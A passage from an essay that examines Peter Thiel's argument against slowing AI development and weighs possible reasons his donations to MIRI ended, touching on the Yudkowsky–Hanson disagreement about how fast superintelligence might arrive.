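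The last part is unfair, since the institute had spent most of those years on that very problem. But the rest could have come from one of Yudkowsky's essays. What Thiel rejects is the remedy. Put together from several talks and interviews, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most technology has stagnated since the 1970s. Computing is the exception, and AI is now almost the only thing moving.
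2. Without growth, people can gain only at each other's expense, and politics becomes more authoritarian.
3. To slow AI down everywhere would require a world government, because one country that carried on would defeat the purpose.
4. That government would justify itself by promising peace and safety, and people would have no way to escape it.
5. It is therefore more dangerous to stop developing AI than to develop it.

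The conclusion depends on how bad AI could be, and Thiel's views on that don't fit together well. If AGI is coming soon and the odds are massively against a friendly one, then pressing ahead would probably lead to extinction, and even a very unpleasant government seems better. He avoids this problem by expecting much less of AI. At COSM he said that whether AGI would ever arrive was above his pay grade, and in 2025 he compared AI to the early internet. But he also told Douthat that he wasn't sure such an AI would be enough to end the stagnation, in which case slowing it down would do less harm than his argument assumes.

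LessWrong readers complained that Thiel gave no technical reasons for thinking the danger small. One defended him anyway, saying engineers had always kept building and dealt with bad side effects as they arose. Another replied that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about exactly this. Hanson expects people to have enough time to fix problems as machines improve, while Yudkowsky thinks the first superintelligence could arrive too quickly for that, so people would have to solve them beforehand.

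People outside Yudkowsky's circle now want to slow down too. Tuddenham reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to deliberately slow down so that safety work could catch up, and that Altman and Musk publicly backed him. Thiel can take this as further proof that Yudkowsky's ideas have spread through the industry, but people who build powerful systems may also have found their own reasons to worry about them.

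### Other reasons the gifts might have ended

When Thiel spoke about the institute at Stanford and Oxford, he did not mention his donations or say why they had stopped. His disappointment is the obvious explanation, and the date fits. But he was recalling that disappointment seven years later, after Yudkowsky's pessimism had become famous, and people can easily explain an old decision by the reasons they would have for it now. Several other things also happened around the time the donations stopped.

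Thiel's investment in DeepMind probably doesn't explain why he turned away from the institute. He invested in about 2010 and kept giving to the institute for four more years. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, which would have left him with more money to give away. His final gift to the institute came nearly a year after the sale.

Breakout Labs was among Thiel's other enthusiasms in September 2014. A profile in Fortune (2014) describes it as a programme that backs startups too speculative for angel investors or even government grants. It funds only "hard tech", which excludes companies that focus on information technology. Within months Thiel had promised MIRI another $250,000, so his interest in Breakout Labs didn't rule out supporting MIRI, and his foundation could easily have afforded to keep funding both.

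A better explanation is that MIRI no longer needed him. In 2007 Thiel said he wanted to fund things that nobody else would. By 2015 others were funding AI safety. Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute that January for research on it, and donations to MIRI rose that year without Thiel. By his own rule, this would have been a sensible reason to stop. But he has never offered this explanation, and a donor who left because the cause was doing well would have little reason to sound so bitter about it.

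In December 2015, about when Thiel would have been deciding on another winter gift to MIRI, OpenAI announced itself as a nonprofit and named him among its backers. It planned to build advanced AI and make sure that it benefited everyone. That is nearly how Thiel, speaking at Stanford, described the early Singularity Institute. How much he gave OpenAI is unclear, and no document shows that it got money he would otherwise have sent to MIRI. But his support suggests that he had not tired of charities that worried about AI, and may just have preferred one that planned to build it.

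Soares also replaced Muehlhauser as MIRI's director in mid-2015. Charities often lose a donor or two when their director changes, but there is no sign that Thiel was close to Muehlhauser.

Mathematics probably did not drive Thiel away, at least not directly. He kept giving for two years after the institute made it the main priority in 2013, and on easier terms the second time. His later complaints are about speed, pessimism and world government, never about mathematics.

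The turn to mathematics may have mattered indirectly. To concentrate on research, the institute sold the Summit, the part of its work that had most obviously suited Thiel and the yearly event where he met its people among others who shared his hopes. That left a small office writing papers on why a machine can't prove that its successor's reasoning is sound. Yudkowsky regarded those papers as early steps towards building a safe AGI. But Thiel had invested in DeepMind and watched it go from an idea to a sale to Google in about four years, and the institute could easily have looked to him like a group that was "not working that hard" on building one.
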